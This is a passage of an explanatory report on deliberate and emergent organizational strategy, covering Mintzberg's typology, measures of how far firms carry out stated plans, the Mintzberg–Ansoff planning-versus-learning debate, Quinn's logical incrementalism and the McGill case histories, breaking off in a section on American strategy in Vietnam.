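# Deliberate and emergent strategy: how far organizations act on their stated plans

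## Intended, realized and emergent strategy: the terms and how to measure the gap

In the study of organizations, "strategy" can mean either what the leaders of a company, ministry or army say it will do or what it actually did. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University in Montreal, distinguished the two in the 1970s, and researchers who study the gap between them still largely use his terms. The gap matters to outsiders who need to know how far they can rely on a large organization's stated plans, such as an investor reading a company's three-year plan or a regulator who has accepted a firm's written commitments.

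### Five kinds of strategy

Intended strategy is what an organization's leaders say or plan, before acting, that it will do. Realized strategy is the pattern that an observer finds afterwards in what the organization did. Mintzberg's diagram, which textbooks still reproduce, shows an arrow running from intended to realized strategy. Part of the intention drops off on the way as unrealized strategy. The part that arrives is deliberate strategy, a realized pattern that the leaders had intended. Other arrows join the main one to show emergent strategy, a realized pattern that formed without intentions or despite them.

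The board of a hypothetical supermarket chain plans to open large stores on the edges of towns and sell clothing in them. The chain opens the stores but never stocks the clothing. One store manager adds a pharmacy counter because customers keep asking for one, other managers copy her, and after six years most of the stores have a pharmacy. The large stores are deliberate strategy, the clothing is unrealized strategy and the pharmacies are emergent strategy. If the chain had stocked the clothing and sold none, the clothing would be a deliberate strategy that failed, because "unrealized" means only that the organization did not do what it planned.

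An emergent strategy can be made up of intended actions. Every manager in the example meant to install her own counter, but nobody intended the pattern across the chain. An emergent strategy can also come from the top of an organization. Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a chapter in an online textbook, names opportunism by chief executives as probably the most important reason why realized strategies depart from intended ones. Its example is Huanxi Media, a Chinese film company that lost access to cinemas because of the coronavirus just before the New Year holiday of 2020. Within 24 hours, the company had closed a $91 million deal to release its film online with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The choice was fully conscious, but one deal is not, strictly, a strategy, because a single action has no pattern. It would take several more online releases to form one,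 and the textbook mentions that the two companies were already preparing a further collaboration.

### A pattern in a stream of actions

Strategy was usually defined as a plan. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), Mintzberg objected that this definition leads people who look back at a consistent course of action and call it a strategy to assume, without checking, that somebody planned it. He proposed defining a strategy instead as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". Under this definition, a company that has bought one rival a year for twelve years has a strategy of growth by acquisition, even if no document ever proposed it. A researcher can then establish the pattern and the plan from separate records before comparing them.

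The word "decisions" was also a problem. A decision is a commitment to act, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from evidence such as board minutes or a new factory. But boards vote for things that never happen, and organizations do things for years that no one can remember having decided. Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, treated "decision" as a construct that observers create to explain behaviour. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, criticized three decades of research for describing decisions as discrete and concrete events, and asked their field to face the ambiguities in how commitment relates to action. In *Tracking Strategies*, Mintzberg later dropped the word and defined realized strategy as a pattern in a stream of actions.

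For an outsider, a board resolution is a statement of intention, like a press release. A study that counts the resolution as proof that the company kept its word will overstate the company's reliability, since the board may approve a plant that the company never builds.

One drawback of this definition is that identifying a pattern is partly a matter of judgement. Two historians could divide the same thirty years of a firm's life into different strategies, and anyone who looks for consistency in a long enough series of actions will find some. Another drawback is that a pattern alone doesn't show whether anyone intended it. To establish intent, a researcher needs evidence from before the action, such as a dated plan or a speech, because people who describe their intentions afterwards already know how things turned out.

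### The two extremes

Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treated deliberate and emergent strategy as the two ends of a continuum, with real strategies somewhere between them. They set three conditions that a perfectly deliberate strategy must meet.

1. The organization had precise intentions, in enough concrete detail that nobody could doubt afterwards what its leaders wanted before they acted.
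2. Virtually everyone in the organization shared these intentions, either as their own or because they accepted them from the leaders.
3. The organization realized the intentions exactly, without interference from any outside force such as a market, a technology or a government.

Each condition is hard to meet in practice. Leaders often keep their goals vague, sometimes because they cannot agree on anything more specific. The Oregon State University textbook describes intended strategy as the result of negotiation, bargaining and compromise among many people and groups, and those who lose out may accept the outcome without much enthusiasm. An organization escapes outside interference only if its surroundings are predictable or harmless, or if it controls them. The textbook gives the Roman Catholic Church and national postal services as examples of organizations stable enough to plan in some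 detail, which suggests that few organizations are.

A strategy is perfectly emergent when an organization acts consistently over time without any intention to do so. Without that consistency, there is no strategy. This extreme must be rare too, because people in organizations nearly always intend something, even if it is only a clerk's wish to handle this week's cases as she handled last week's. Mintzberg (1979) remarked from experience that almost all strategies seem to be at least partly emergent. That is a researcher's impression after about eight years of studies, not a measure of how large the emergent part is.

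An organization can meet one of the three conditions for perfect deliberateness without meeting the others. A political movement may have a vague goal that every member shares, while a company may have an exact plan that only its headquarters believes in. Both fall short of perfect deliberateness, but the continuum gives no way to decide which falls shorter. A position "towards the deliberate end" can therefore describe quite different situations, and the types that Mintzberg and Waters placed along the continuum are more informative than the continuum itself.

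### Eight types, from planned to imposed

Mintzberg and Waters drew these eight types from histories of single organizations, most of which cover several decades. The types differ mainly in who holds the intention and who controls the action.

In a planned strategy, central leaders write down their intentions in detail and control the action through budgets, schedules and formal checks on whether subordinates keep to them. This depends on outside conditions not disrupting the plan, so it suits a railway laying a new line better than a fashion house. Of the eight types, it gives an outsider the most evidence to work with, provided they can obtain the plan.

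An entrepreneurial strategy is the vision of one person, typically an owner who runs the firm and controls it through direct orders. The firm's actions may be very consistent, but the vision often exists only in the owner's head, and the owner can change it overnight without consulting anyone. Such a strategy can look emergent to outsiders, even though the owner fully intended it, because they had no written plan to read beforehand.

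Mintzberg and Waters call a strategy ideological when members share its intention as a set of beliefs, as in a religious order. Members need little supervision because they have absorbed the beliefs through training and long association, and they control their own actions accordingly. These shared beliefs also make the strategy hard to change, because a new leader would have to convert everybody. A stated creed may therefore be a better guide to the next twenty years than a company's plan is to the next five, although the creed will be far less exact.

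In an umbrella strategy, the leaders intend only part of what the organization does. They set boundaries or broad targets, and other people choose and control the particular actions within them. A manufacturer's directors might decide to sell only at the expensive end of the market and let the designers work out what to sell. Mintzberg and Waters regard such a strategy as deliberately emergent because the leaders want the details to form without them. An outsider may be able to rely on the boundary but would be unwise to predict the products from it.

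Leaders who follow a process strategy control how the organization makes its choices, such as whom it hires, how it divides into units and which units get money to experiment. They leave the content of the strategy to the people they have put in place, without even setting boundaries for it. For example, the director of a research institute might appoint good scientists and let them choose their subjects. Her public statements may be sincere but still give little idea of what the institute will be studying in ten years.

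In an unconnected strategy, one person or unit with a great deal of freedom follows a consistent course that the centre never intended or has even forbidden. Because the unit holds the intention and controls the action, the strategy may be fully deliberate for the unit, though it is emergent for the organization. Whether a strategy is deliberate therefore depends on whose intentions count. An outsider who reads only headquarters documents will miss an unconnected strategy.

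The pharmacies in the supermarket example are a consensus strategy. Many people adjust to one another until they are all doing much the same thing, without any central or common intention beforehand. They control the pattern collectively, with no individual in charge. The name is slightly misleading, since they need not have met to agree on anything.

Finally, an imposed strategy comes from outside the organization, as do control over it and any intention behind it. A ministry may order a state-owned airline to buy a certain aircraft, or a market may close off every option but one. The organization can later adopt such a strategy as its own, which makes it deliberate from then on. A company's own statements are little help in predicting the arrival of an imposed strategy. In the airline's case, an outsider would do better to watch the ministry.

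The typology does not show how common each type is. It gives good reasons to expect that some organizations' statements will be more reliable guides to their actions than others', and to consider who in the organization is speaking. But estimating how far stated intentions hold in general requires counting how often organizations carry them out.

### Carried out, successful, predictive

People who discuss the reliability of plans tend to mix up three questions, which need to be separated before anything is counted: whether the organization carried out the plan, whether the plan succeeded, and whether stating the plan helped anyone predict what the organization would do.

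The Oregon State University chapter shows how easily carrying out a plan can be confused with getting good results from it. It introduces the difference between intended and realized strategy by saying that a good plan does not guarantee a good outcome, and lists possible causes of a poor outcome: a badly constructed plan, competitors who undermine its expected advantages, and poor execution. Only poor execution bears on whether the organization did what it intended. A company can lose money because it fully carried out a badly constructed plan, or prosper after dropping its plan in the first month.

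The distinction matters even more for a case in the same chapter. Under the label "Realized Strategy", the textbook describes how Evergrande, then China's most indebted property developer, promised around 2020 to cut its interest-bearing debt by 150 billion yuan a year for three years and to slow its expansion. This was an intended strategy, which analysts doubted, and none of it had been realized at that point. Evergrande defaulted in December 2021. The default shows that the strategy did not succeed, but not whether Evergrande carried it out, because a company can reduce one kind of debt on schedule and still run out of cash. To find out, a researcher would have to go through the accounts year by year.

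How well a stated plan predicts what a company will do is separate from both. If a company announces 10,000 job cuts and makes 7,000, it has not carried out the plan as stated, but anyone who took the announcement seriously was better prepared than someone who expected no cuts. A company that announces it will go on selling insurance, and does, has carried out its plan completely, but the announcement didn't help anyone predict what it would do.

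### Three measures and a worked example

Studies of the gap between plans and actions report their results in many forms, which makes them hard to compare. The three measures below are this report's own way of comparing them and do not come from Mintzberg.

The realization rate is the share of intended actions that the organization carried out. The planned share is the share of the organization's actions that it had intended beforehand. The predictive gain is how much better a statement predicts action than a baseline, usually the organization's past behaviour.

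Suppose a firm announces ten moves for the next three years. In that time, it carries out six of them and takes fifteen significant actions in all.

| | Carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 | 4 |
| Not announced | 9 | no sensible count |

The firm carried out 6 of its 10 announced moves, so its realization rate is 60%. It made 15 moves in all, so its planned share is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. A supplier who has invested because of one announced move cares about the realization rate, while someone who lives next to the firm's factory and wants no surprises cares more about the planned share, because the firm didn't announce most of what it did. The two figures can differ widely. A government that keeps all of its ten promises and takes two hundred other important measures has a realization rate of 100% and a planned share of about 5%.

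The nine unannounced actions are emergent strategy only if they form a pattern, and they may just be unrelated responses to events. Some may also have been part of a plan the firm kept private, so a planned share based on public announcements is a lower limit on how much the firm had planned.

Comparing two forecasters shows the predictive gain. One has read the announcement and expects all ten moves, while the other has not seen it and expects the firm to carry on as before. If five of the six completed moves continued past practice, the first forecaster foresaw six of the fifteen actions and the second foresaw at least five. Reading the announcement therefore helped the first forecaster foresee one more action in fifteen, a gain of about 7 percentage points, or less if any of the nine unannounced actions were also routine. If all six completed moves had been new departures, the realization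 rate and the planned share would still be 60% and 40%, but the second forecaster would have foreseen none of the six.

The comparison can be worse for the announcement once false alarms are counted, because its reader also expected four moves that never came. If those four were all new departures, the forecaster who relied on habit was right not to expect them, and judged nine of the ten announced moves correctly against the reader's six. In practice an outsider can use both the record and the announcement. The announcement then adds only its five new moves, of which the firm made one. A one-in-five chance is too low to rely on, but it may still be a valuable warning if nobody would otherwise have thought the move likely.

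All three measures depend on what counts as one move. If a firm promises to open five branches and opens four, its realization rate on that item is zero if the promise counts as one move and 80% if it counts as five. Vague intentions push the rate up, because it is hard to show that a company failed to "put customers first". Announcing work that is already half finished also pushes it up. Unless the researcher weights moves by cost or another sign of importance, a new logo counts as much as a merger. The textbook claim that organizations realize only 10–30% of their intended strategy looks like a realization rate, but the Oregon State University chapter repeats it without indicating what was counted.

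The way researchers gather evidence also limits which measures they can calculate. A researcher who starts with a list of promises and checks each one can calculate the realization rate, but not the planned share, which requires a total of the organization's actions. A historian who starts with the actions and traces them back to plans can calculate the planned share, but not the realization rate, because they have no full list of intentions and may miss those that left no trace in what the organization did. To calculate the predictive gain, either would also need a forecast based on past behaviour and made without seeing the plan.

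## The dispute between planning and learning, and Quinn's middle position

How well a stated plan predicts action depends partly on how the strategy came about. The plan should be a fair guide when leaders work out a strategy and then carry it out, but if they find their strategy by acting, an earlier plan may describe little of it. Management scholars have argued over these two accounts since the 1960s, most directly in an exchange between Henry Mintzberg and Igor Ansoff in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1990 and 1991.

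### Strategy as design

Kenneth Andrews and his colleagues at Harvard Business School set out the planning view in a 1965 textbook. In their account, the chief executive compares the firm's strengths and weaknesses with the opportunities and threats outside it, looks for strategies that fit both, chooses one and has the organization carry it out. Mintzberg (1990) gave this account its name in *The design school* and held that it underlay almost all the advice in the field.

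Ansoff, who had worked at the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed, published *Corporate Strategy* in the same year. In it, he turned the chief executive's reflections into a formal procedure. Thinkers50's *Strategy, Seriously* describes how the procedure begins with a diagnosis of the firm's situation and guides managers through further steps. Planners do much of the work, and the result is a document.

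Mintzberg recalled, in a conversation published by Puyt and Antoniou (2026) in *Perspectives in Strategy*, that Andrews was himself a heavy critic of strategic planning and saw strategy as a personal and intuitive matter for the chief executive. But Andrews and Ansoff both believed that thinking should come before acting and that an organization's leaders should do the thinking. On either view, the leaders could in principle have given a useful account of their strategy before the organization acted.

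### Strategy as learning

The learning school grew out of the study of government. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued that public administrators do not list all the values at stake, compare every possible policy and choose the best, and that for complex problems they cannot. He said they take one fairly simple goal, think of a few policies close to the present one, compare them from experience and pick one, expecting to return to the problem later.

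In Lindblom's account, administrators choose their goals and policies at the same time. Two councillors may both vote for a new bus route, one to help poor households and the other to reduce traffic. Lindblom treats their agreement on the route as the usual test of a good policy, even if they never agree on its purpose. The council could not state its transport goals clearly, though it might be quite consistent in the routes it approved. Lindblom admitted that administrators who work like this can miss excellent policies that are very different from the present one, and can neglect values that nobody involved defends.

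Mintzberg extended the argument to companies. In *Learning Strategy*, he compares strategies to weeds, which can take root wherever people have the capacity to learn and the resources to support it. For example, an engineer meets a customer, imagines a product and builds it without discussion or a plan. If similar decisions accumulate, they become a strategy. One of his favourite examples, which he repeated to Puyt and Antoniou, comes from IKEA's website. A worker couldn't fit a table into his car, so he took the legs off, and somebody realized that customers would have to do the same. IKEA then began selling unassembled furniture in flat packs.

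The flat-pack story is weak evidence because it is the company's own account of its origins, but it illustrates that a strategy may be emergent only briefly. Once managers design a whole range to fit into flat packs, the pattern is intentional, and their later plans should predict it quite well.

### The exchange of 1990 and 1991

Mintzberg began by listing the premises of the design school. It holds that strategy should come from conscious thought controlled by the chief executive. The process should be simple and informal, and the resulting strategies should be unique, explicit and simple. The premise that matters most for the gap between plans and actions, given in The Business Professor's *Mintzberg's Design School of Strategy*, is that managers can implement a strategy only after they have fully formulated it.

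Mintzberg attacked these premises on three grounds. First, leaders cannot reliably assess their firm's strengths just by thinking about them, because a strength in one market may be useless in another. A radio maker that wonders whether its skills will carry over to televisions has to sell some televisions to find out. Second, making a strategy explicit can make it harder to change, because people who have announced a direction become slower to notice evidence against it. Third, separating formulation from implementation works only if the person at the top can absorb all the relevant information and the situation stays stable while everyone else carries out the plan. He accepted that the model could work where both conditions hold.

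Ansoff (1991), in *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's 'The design school'*, found both the method and the facts of Mintzberg's article deficient. He applied the same tests to Mintzberg's own proposals and concluded that Mintzberg's claims about how managers behave, and how they should behave, contradicted what anyone could observe in current strategic management. Ansoff was defending his life's work, and in a passage that Puyt and Antoniou quote, he introduced himself as a 40-year member of one of the schools that Mintzberg had consigned to obscurity and complained that Mintzberg ignored ways in which it had kept up with changing practice.

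Part of this reply was misdirected, because Mintzberg's article was mainly about Andrews and its premise of a simple, informal process doesn't fit Ansoff's elaborate procedure. Ansoff's stronger argument was that an organization that learns by trial spends money and, above all, time on each failure. If its market changes faster than it can learn, its lessons may come too late to use. Analysis saves time by ruling out bad options before the firm pays to test them, and by letting it start responding before events force it to. Ansoff thought learning by trial could still serve a firm whose surroundings changed slowly and in small steps. Mintzberg held nearly the opposite view, that stable surroundings suit planning and unstable ones call for learning.

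Mintzberg called his answer "Learning 1, Planning 0" and used Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market as his main example. He made a fuller case in the following years. *Rethinking Strategic Planning* traced the fall of strategic planning from the high standing that Ansoff's book had helped to give it. Mintzberg argued that planners wrongly assume that they can forecast the world and produce strategies on schedule, that managers see further when they stand back from daily operations, and that a formal procedure can do creative work. His underlying objection was that strategy requires synthesis, and no amount of analysis, which breaks a problem into parts, can produce it.

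### What the two men disagreed about

Ansoff's point about cost is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a firm could enter any of eight markets, only one would be profitable, and each takes a year to try. If the firm tries them in random order, it will find the right one after 4.5 years on average. Now suppose its planners pick the two most promising markets for it to try first. If the right market is one of the two, the firm finds it after 1.5 years on average. If it isn't, the firm spends two years on the wrong markets and then another 3.5 on average finding the right one, for a total of 5.5 years.

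Planners who include the right market half the time reduce the overall average to 3.5 years, so they are worth having if their analysis takes less than a year. Planners who include it a quarter of the time, which is no better than chance, save no time. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often analysts can be right before anybody has acted, and how long their analysis takes.

The example favors the planners in two ways. It assumes that the firm goes back to the markets they rejected, although managers who have written off a market may never look at it again. It also assumes that the right market was on the list of eight, but neither a planner nor an experimenter will test an option that nobody has thought of. Mintzberg later distinguished running random experiments from simply exposing oneself to surprises in the market.

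The dispute is partly about facts, such as how often analysts are right, whether successful firms had complete strategies before they acted, and whether learning is too slow for fast-changing markets. It is also about what managers should do, such as whether a chief executive should announce a strategy or let planners help create one, and facts only partly settle that. Mintzberg's evidence mostly described what organizations do, while Ansoff mostly recommended what they should do. Evidence that most firms stumble into their strategies wouldn't refute Ansoff, since he could reply that most firms manage badly. But a sound planning procedure that managers don't follow is of little help to an outsider trying to predict what a firm will do.

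### Quinn's logical incrementalism

James Brian Quinn, a management professor at Dartmouth College, looked for an account of strategy-making between formal planning and muddle. In the late 1970s he interviewed executives of large companies about how they had arrived at major changes of strategy, and published his conclusions in *Strategies for Change: Logical Incrementalism* (1980). He found that the full strategy was rarely written down in one place. Different parts of a company, such as those dealing with acquisitions or reorganization, each worked out their own piece at their own pace, and top managers gradually fitted the pieces together.

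Quinn called this "logical" because he believed good managers did it on purpose. They start with a broad idea of where they want to go and make small commitments they can enlarge or abandon, while building support among the people who will carry out the change. They put off specific commitments for as long as they can, because they will know more later. By the time they have a strategy they could announce, parts of it are already in operation.

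One of Quinn's cases was General Mills, the American food company. James McFarland became its chief executive in the late 1960s and decided that his job was to turn a very good company into a great one. He left it to his managers to decide what that meant, and took about 35 of them away for three days. After agreeing on broad financial goals, they split into small groups and discussed what makes a company great in the eyes of shareholders, employees and the public. On the second day they compared General Mills with that ideal, and on the third they discussed how to close the gap.

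In Quinn's account, the meeting produced a broad agreement, not a list of companies to buy, and managers used this agreement over the next few years as they surveyed possible fields, grew comfortable with some of them, and bought and sold businesses. In 1970 General Mills bought Red Lobster, then a handful of seafood restaurants in Florida. Buying such a small chain let the company learn the restaurant trade before it spent heavily on expansion. General Mills added Eddie Bauer, an outdoor clothing business, in 1971 and Talbots, a women's clothing retailer, in 1973.

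McFarland had good reasons to stay vague. If he had announced in 1969 that a flour and cereal company would go into restaurants and clothing, managers in the food divisions would have had something definite to oppose. Subordinates with other ideas might have kept them to themselves, and competitors and sellers would have known what he wanted. Withdrawing would have been embarrassing if the first restaurants had lost money. Executives generally gave Quinn reasons of this kind: a specific goal closes off alternatives, gives opponents a target, and is hard to take back.

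The same vagueness made the goal almost useless to an outsider trying to predict what General Mills would do. Nobody could have deduced from a wish to be great that the company would move into seafood restaurants. Its record was a better guide, because it had been buying toy makers since the mid-1960s and was clearly willing to go beyond food. As with any vague intention, the goal's realization rate means very little, and its predictive gain is close to zero.

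If Quinn is right, leaders are vaguest about the decisions that are most uncertain or contested, which are the ones outsiders most want to know about. When leaders finally state a specific goal, it may describe work already under way, so outsiders learn little from it even if the goal is met. They would learn more from early commitments, such as a small acquisition in an unfamiliar industry or a new laboratory with a dozen staff.

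### Method or muddle?

Quinn's evidence came largely from executives describing changes they had already made. An executive who did not know what he was doing has good reason to say afterwards that he was keeping his options open. His company's records might look much like those of a skilful incrementalist, with vague statements and small steps followed by a late announcement.

Fieldwork gives this worry some support. *Planning in Organisations*, a study of a health authority and a school, considered two models of planning, one as rational control and the other as a response to circumstances. It found that people in both settings used both models, to do their planning and to account for it. A manager's description of a planning process is therefore poor evidence of which process took place, whether the manager claims to have planned everything or to have worked it out along the way.

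Quinn has a partial answer to the charge of hindsight. McFarland's meeting took place before the acquisitions, so the search for a direction was not invented afterwards, but the link between the meeting and any particular purchase still depends on what people said later. Skilful incrementalism should also leave evidence that distinguishes it from muddling. Managers who are really experimenting decide beforehand what they hope to learn, compare the results and close down the trials that fail. If a company's files show small projects that nobody reviewed or stopped, its executives were probably muddling, even if they told the interviewer otherwise.

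### Is "emergent" too easy a label?

A more basic complaint about the learning school is that the term "emergent" may fit any outcome, since hardly any real strategy meets all three conditions for perfect deliberateness.

Alfred Chandler, a business historian, studied four large American corporations and concluded in 1962 that top managers had set strategy first and then reorganized the companies to fit it. Robert Burgelman, a management scholar, reexamined Chandler's cases in 1983 and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that lower-level managers had begun projects outside the existing strategy, and that top managers had approved the successful ones and later recognized them as corporate strategy.

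Dated records can still show whether the label fits. Chandler and Burgelman could have settled part of their disagreement by establishing from the archives who proposed each project and when. They would still have disagreed about how much weight to give final approval. Chandler thought it decisive because top managers could compare proposals from several departments, while Burgelman doubted that top managers, at least at the chemical company du Pont, had much influence over which proposals reached them.

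The label is therefore usable, but sorting strategies after the event predicts nothing. To make a testable prediction, the learning school has to say where emergent strategy will do better than planning. Mintzberg did so when he recommended incremental learning especially for unstable environments.

### A test on 656 firms

Brews and Hunt (1999) tested that claim in *Learning to plan and planning to learn* by analysing the planning practices of 656 firms. They asked whether a firm's environment changed its need for formal planning or the direction of the relationship between planning and performance. If Mintzberg was right, formal planning should help less in unstable environments, or even do harm, and incrementalism should replace it.

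Brews and Hunt found that formal planning and incrementalism were both part of good planning, especially in unstable environments. Firms in unstable environments had far better developed planning capabilities than firms in stable ones and were more willing to change their plans. They also found that planning was associated with performance only in firms that had been doing it for at least four years.

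This counts against Mintzberg's advice to rely on learning when conditions are unstable, but it doesn't vindicate Ansoff, because the better planners were also incrementalists. Brews and Hunt claimed in their subtitle to be resolving the debate, which is too strong for a study of associations. The four-year threshold, for example, may mean that firms need practice before planning helps, or that firms in trouble give up planning early, so those still planning after four years are the healthier ones. The wider literature on whether planning improves performance has the same problem.

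Brews and Hunt measured how firms planned and how they performed, not whether they carried out their plans. Their finding about flexibility still matters to anyone relying on a plan, because a firm in an unstable industry may plan carefully and yet be quick to revise what it planned. Careful planning therefore does not guarantee that the firm will stick to a particular plan, and the plan's date matters a good deal.

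### What later work kept

Some participants never changed their positions. In *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, Mintzberg quotes a 2007 interview in which Michael Porter, the Harvard authority on competition, took Mintzberg to be saying that managers should not develop a strategy in advance, and completely rejected that premise. But Mintzberg had left planners a substantial job. In the second part of *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, he wrote that strategic planning should have been called "strategic programming", because planners work out the consequences of strategies already created by a leader's vision or other people's learning. For example, an airline that has decided to fly to Asia still needs someone to schedule the aircraft, crews and landing slots.

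Organizations ought to carry out a high proportion of plans of this sort, since they have already chosen their course and may have started on it. The plans will add most to predictions of what the organization does when the leader's vision is new and nobody has yet acted on it.

By the end of the 1990s Mintzberg treated planning and learning as two of ten schools of thought on strategy. In *Reflecting on the Strategy Process*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he and Joseph Lampel concluded that the schools described both different processes and different parts of one process. Ansoff's position had broadened as well. In *Ansoff revisited*, Moussetis (2011) reviewed 40 years of Ansoff's work and found that it connected with virtually every school, though academics had largely overlooked what he wrote after 1990.

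Later researchers have often treated learning as something that good planners do. *Knowledge Management Activities and Strategic Planning Capability Development*, a survey of British high-technology firms, traced the ability to plan to wide sharing of information and to organizational memory. In other words, firms plan better when they retain what they have learned. Kools and George (2020) made a similar case for the public sector in *The learning organization*. Using the Welsh school system as their example, they argued that public strategies succeed only if organizations keep learning from their successes and failures.

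Puyt and Antoniou conclude that most organizations need both planning and learning, and that the dispute may never be resolved. They are probably right, but an outsider can't use that conclusion to judge which parts of a plan to believe. A 1997 study of six computer firms by Shona Brown and Kathleen Eisenhardt is more helpful. The firms that managed their product ranges well fixed some things in advance, including responsibilities, project priorities and the time between projects. Within those limits, their engineers improvised, and managers tried out possible futures cheaply with experimental products and customer alliances. Two of the less successful firms had based their products on a single forecast, and another simply reacted to events. Someone who had seen a successful firm's plans could have relied on its timetable and priorities, but not on its description of the products.

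## Histories that follow one organization for decades

In 1971, Mintzberg and his colleagues at McGill began a series of histories on which he based his claim that strategies often form without a plan. Each history follows one organization, usually for three or four decades, and compares what it did with what its leaders had intended. Mintzberg collected eleven of them in *Tracking Strategies*. Six are about businesses, two are about government, and the others are about an architectural firm, a university and Mintzberg himself as a professor.

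### How the McGill researchers tracked a strategy

In *Strategy Formation in an Adhocracy*, Mintzberg and McHugh explain a four-step method for studying one organization over decades. They used it to follow the National Film Board of Canada, a federal agency that mainly makes short documentaries, from its founding in 1939 to 1975.

1. They searched film catalogues, annual reports and internal documents for traces of decisions and actions, and sorted these by area, such as staffing, distribution and film content. They also recorded outside events and signs of how well the Board was doing.
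2. They put the actions in date order, plotted them where they could, and looked for consistencies over time. Each consistency counted as a strategy. By lining up the strategies on one time scale, they divided the Board's history into periods.
3. They studied each period through reports and interviews, to explain the major changes. Some of the people they interviewed had worked at the Board for thirty or forty years.
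4. They interpreted each period and the history as a whole, considering, for example, which strategies had been deliberate and how leaders and outside events had affected them.

The researchers identified a pattern before they asked anyone to explain it. A retired manager who is asked what the strategy was in 1955 can give almost any answer. If the question is why the Board suddenly made so many half-hour films, the interviewer can check the answer against the catalogue. Mintzberg and McHugh found that specific questions helped people remember and reduced distortion.

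They preferred studying archives to watching an organization at work because a strategy can last for decades. An observer who spent two years at the Film Board might have seen no change of strategy.

The researchers assigned each of the Board's 2,839 original films to one of 37 content categories, based partly on the Board's own catalogues. Two people separately coded the films from three years in the 1970s and agreed almost completely. This is good evidence that the categories were clear, but coders who agree that certain films are about farming could still disagree about whether a run of them is a strategy.

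Mintzberg and McHugh set numerical thresholds to find patterns in these figures. They called five or fewer films a year in a category a "trickle", and a jump of five films that lasted only a year or two a "blip". Some blips would have occurred by chance. The Board made about 77 films a year, or roughly two per category. If filmmakers had chosen subjects at random from 37 equally popular categories, the whole period would have contained about seven isolated one-year jumps of at least five films, but a category would almost never have stayed at seven or more films for three years in a row. One busy year is therefore weak evidence of a strategy. A concentration that lasts several years almost certainly has a cause, though not necessarily a plan, since filmmakers may copy each other or respond to the same events.

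Comparing an organization's past actions with its intentions is difficult. Mirabeau, Maguire and Hardy (2018) explain in *Bridging practice and process research to study transient manifestations of strategy* that a researcher who calls a strategy emergent has to show that it does not match earlier statements of intent. But when no plan can be found, the organization may have had one and not kept it, so gaps in an archive can make its strategies look more emergent than they were.

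Researchers also have to decide whose intentions count. Mintzberg and McHugh thought an intention had to be broadly shared to belong to the organization. Fewer strategies count as deliberate under that definition than under one based on what the leaders planned. They warned that a detailed plan may be a fantasy or a ploy to fool competitors, so even a dated document does not prove what its writers intended.

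### Films that nobody ordered

In 1975, the Film Board had about 950 permanent staff. It was what Mintzberg calls an adhocracy, an organization in which experts from different departments form a temporary team for each project and coordinate mainly by adjusting to one another. Ideas for films generally came from filmmakers, who discussed them with an executive producer and then proposed them to a committee. The committee included elected representatives of the filmmakers, people from the marketing branch and two directors. Its choices needed approval from the Film Commissioner, who ran the Board and almost always approved them.

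The Commissioner approved 75 films one at a time, which is different from intending a pattern among them, so the approvals alone are poor evidence that the Commissioner decided what the Board produced. The clearest exception was the work the Board did under contract for other government departments, such as training films for the police. These commissions made up a quarter of all its films, and an outsider could have predicted them from the contracts.

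The lengths of the Board's films reflect its move into television. From 1953 to 1957, the number of films lasting 12 to 15 minutes rose sharply, followed by the number lasting 26 to 30 minutes. These films fitted the programme slots of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's new network, and Mintzberg and McHugh inferred a strategy of making films for television. In the mid-1960s, the Board began making significant numbers of films longer than an hour, which they took as the start of a feature-film strategy.

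Don Owen, the director of one of the early features, *Nobody Waved Good-bye* (1964), was supposed to make a half-hour film about young offenders but made a full-length drama instead. Features are hard to place in schools or short television slots, so the distribution staff have to find cinemas for them. The next filmmaker who wants to make a long film can then cite the earlier one and rely on colleagues who know how to sell it, so making features can become a strategy without anyone proposing it.

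Mintzberg and McHugh describe other ways strategies formed at the Board. Filmmakers might make a few films at a time on one subject for years before it spread through the organization, or many of them might turn to the same kind of work at about the same time. The Board's work also alternated between converging on a few themes and spreading out again. They conclude with a "grass roots" model of strategy formation.

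The Board's stated plans would have been little help in predicting its move into features. An outsider would have learned more by noticing the first long film and finding out whether the distribution staff had managed to place it. Even that would have been a weak signal, because most unusual films are not followed by others like them.

### Plans that elaborate an existing course

Air Canada, which belonged to the Canadian government, was a very different organization. An airline has to order aircraft years before it can fly them, and the arrival of a new type affects its routes, crews, maintenance and borrowing. If one department departs from the plan, the others soon have a problem. Mintzberg, Pierre Brunet and James Waters tracked the airline from 1937 to 1976 and found detailed planning, but very little change in its basic strategy once it had built up its network. They called their study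 *Does Planning Impede Strategic Thinking?*

Mintzberg and McHugh drew a similar conclusion from the histories completed by 1985. Large, formal organizations seemed to elaborate, extrapolate or copy existing strategies more than they formulated radically new ones. An outsider who reads such an organization's plan learns mostly details. Anyone could have predicted that Air Canada would keep flying scheduled routes, but not which aircraft it would buy or when they would arrive.

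Air Canada might have stayed on much the same course without planners, because the government owned it and regulated its routes. Its history therefore doesn't show that planning prevented the airline from changing. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to study airlines that planned less under similar rules, or an airline with similar planners and more freedom.

The history of Steinberg, a Montreal supermarket chain, shows another reason to write a plan. Its owner, Sam Steinberg, largely kept the strategy in his head. When the company needed to raise money from outside investors in the 1950s to expand into shopping centres, it had to explain how it would use the money. Mintzberg and Waters concluded that this planning spelled out and justified a vision Steinberg already had, rather than producing the strategy.

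This plan was probably a fairly good guide to what the company would do next, because the owner had already decided and investors would notice if he departed from it. But outsiders who waited for the document would have learned of the new direction only when Steinberg needed money.

### Vietnam: a plan that changed and a plan that failed

One of the first two histories Mintzberg completed covers American strategy in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973. It includes one intention that the government did not carry out and another that it carried out without achieving its aim.

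After taking office in 1961, President John F. Kennedy greatly increased the number of American military advisers in South Vietnam. They were supposed to train and advise the South Vietnamese army, which would do the fighting. By the end of 1963, about 16,000 American military personnel were in the country, and many were fighting. American pilots flew combat missions, and advisers who accompanied patrols came under fire and shot back.

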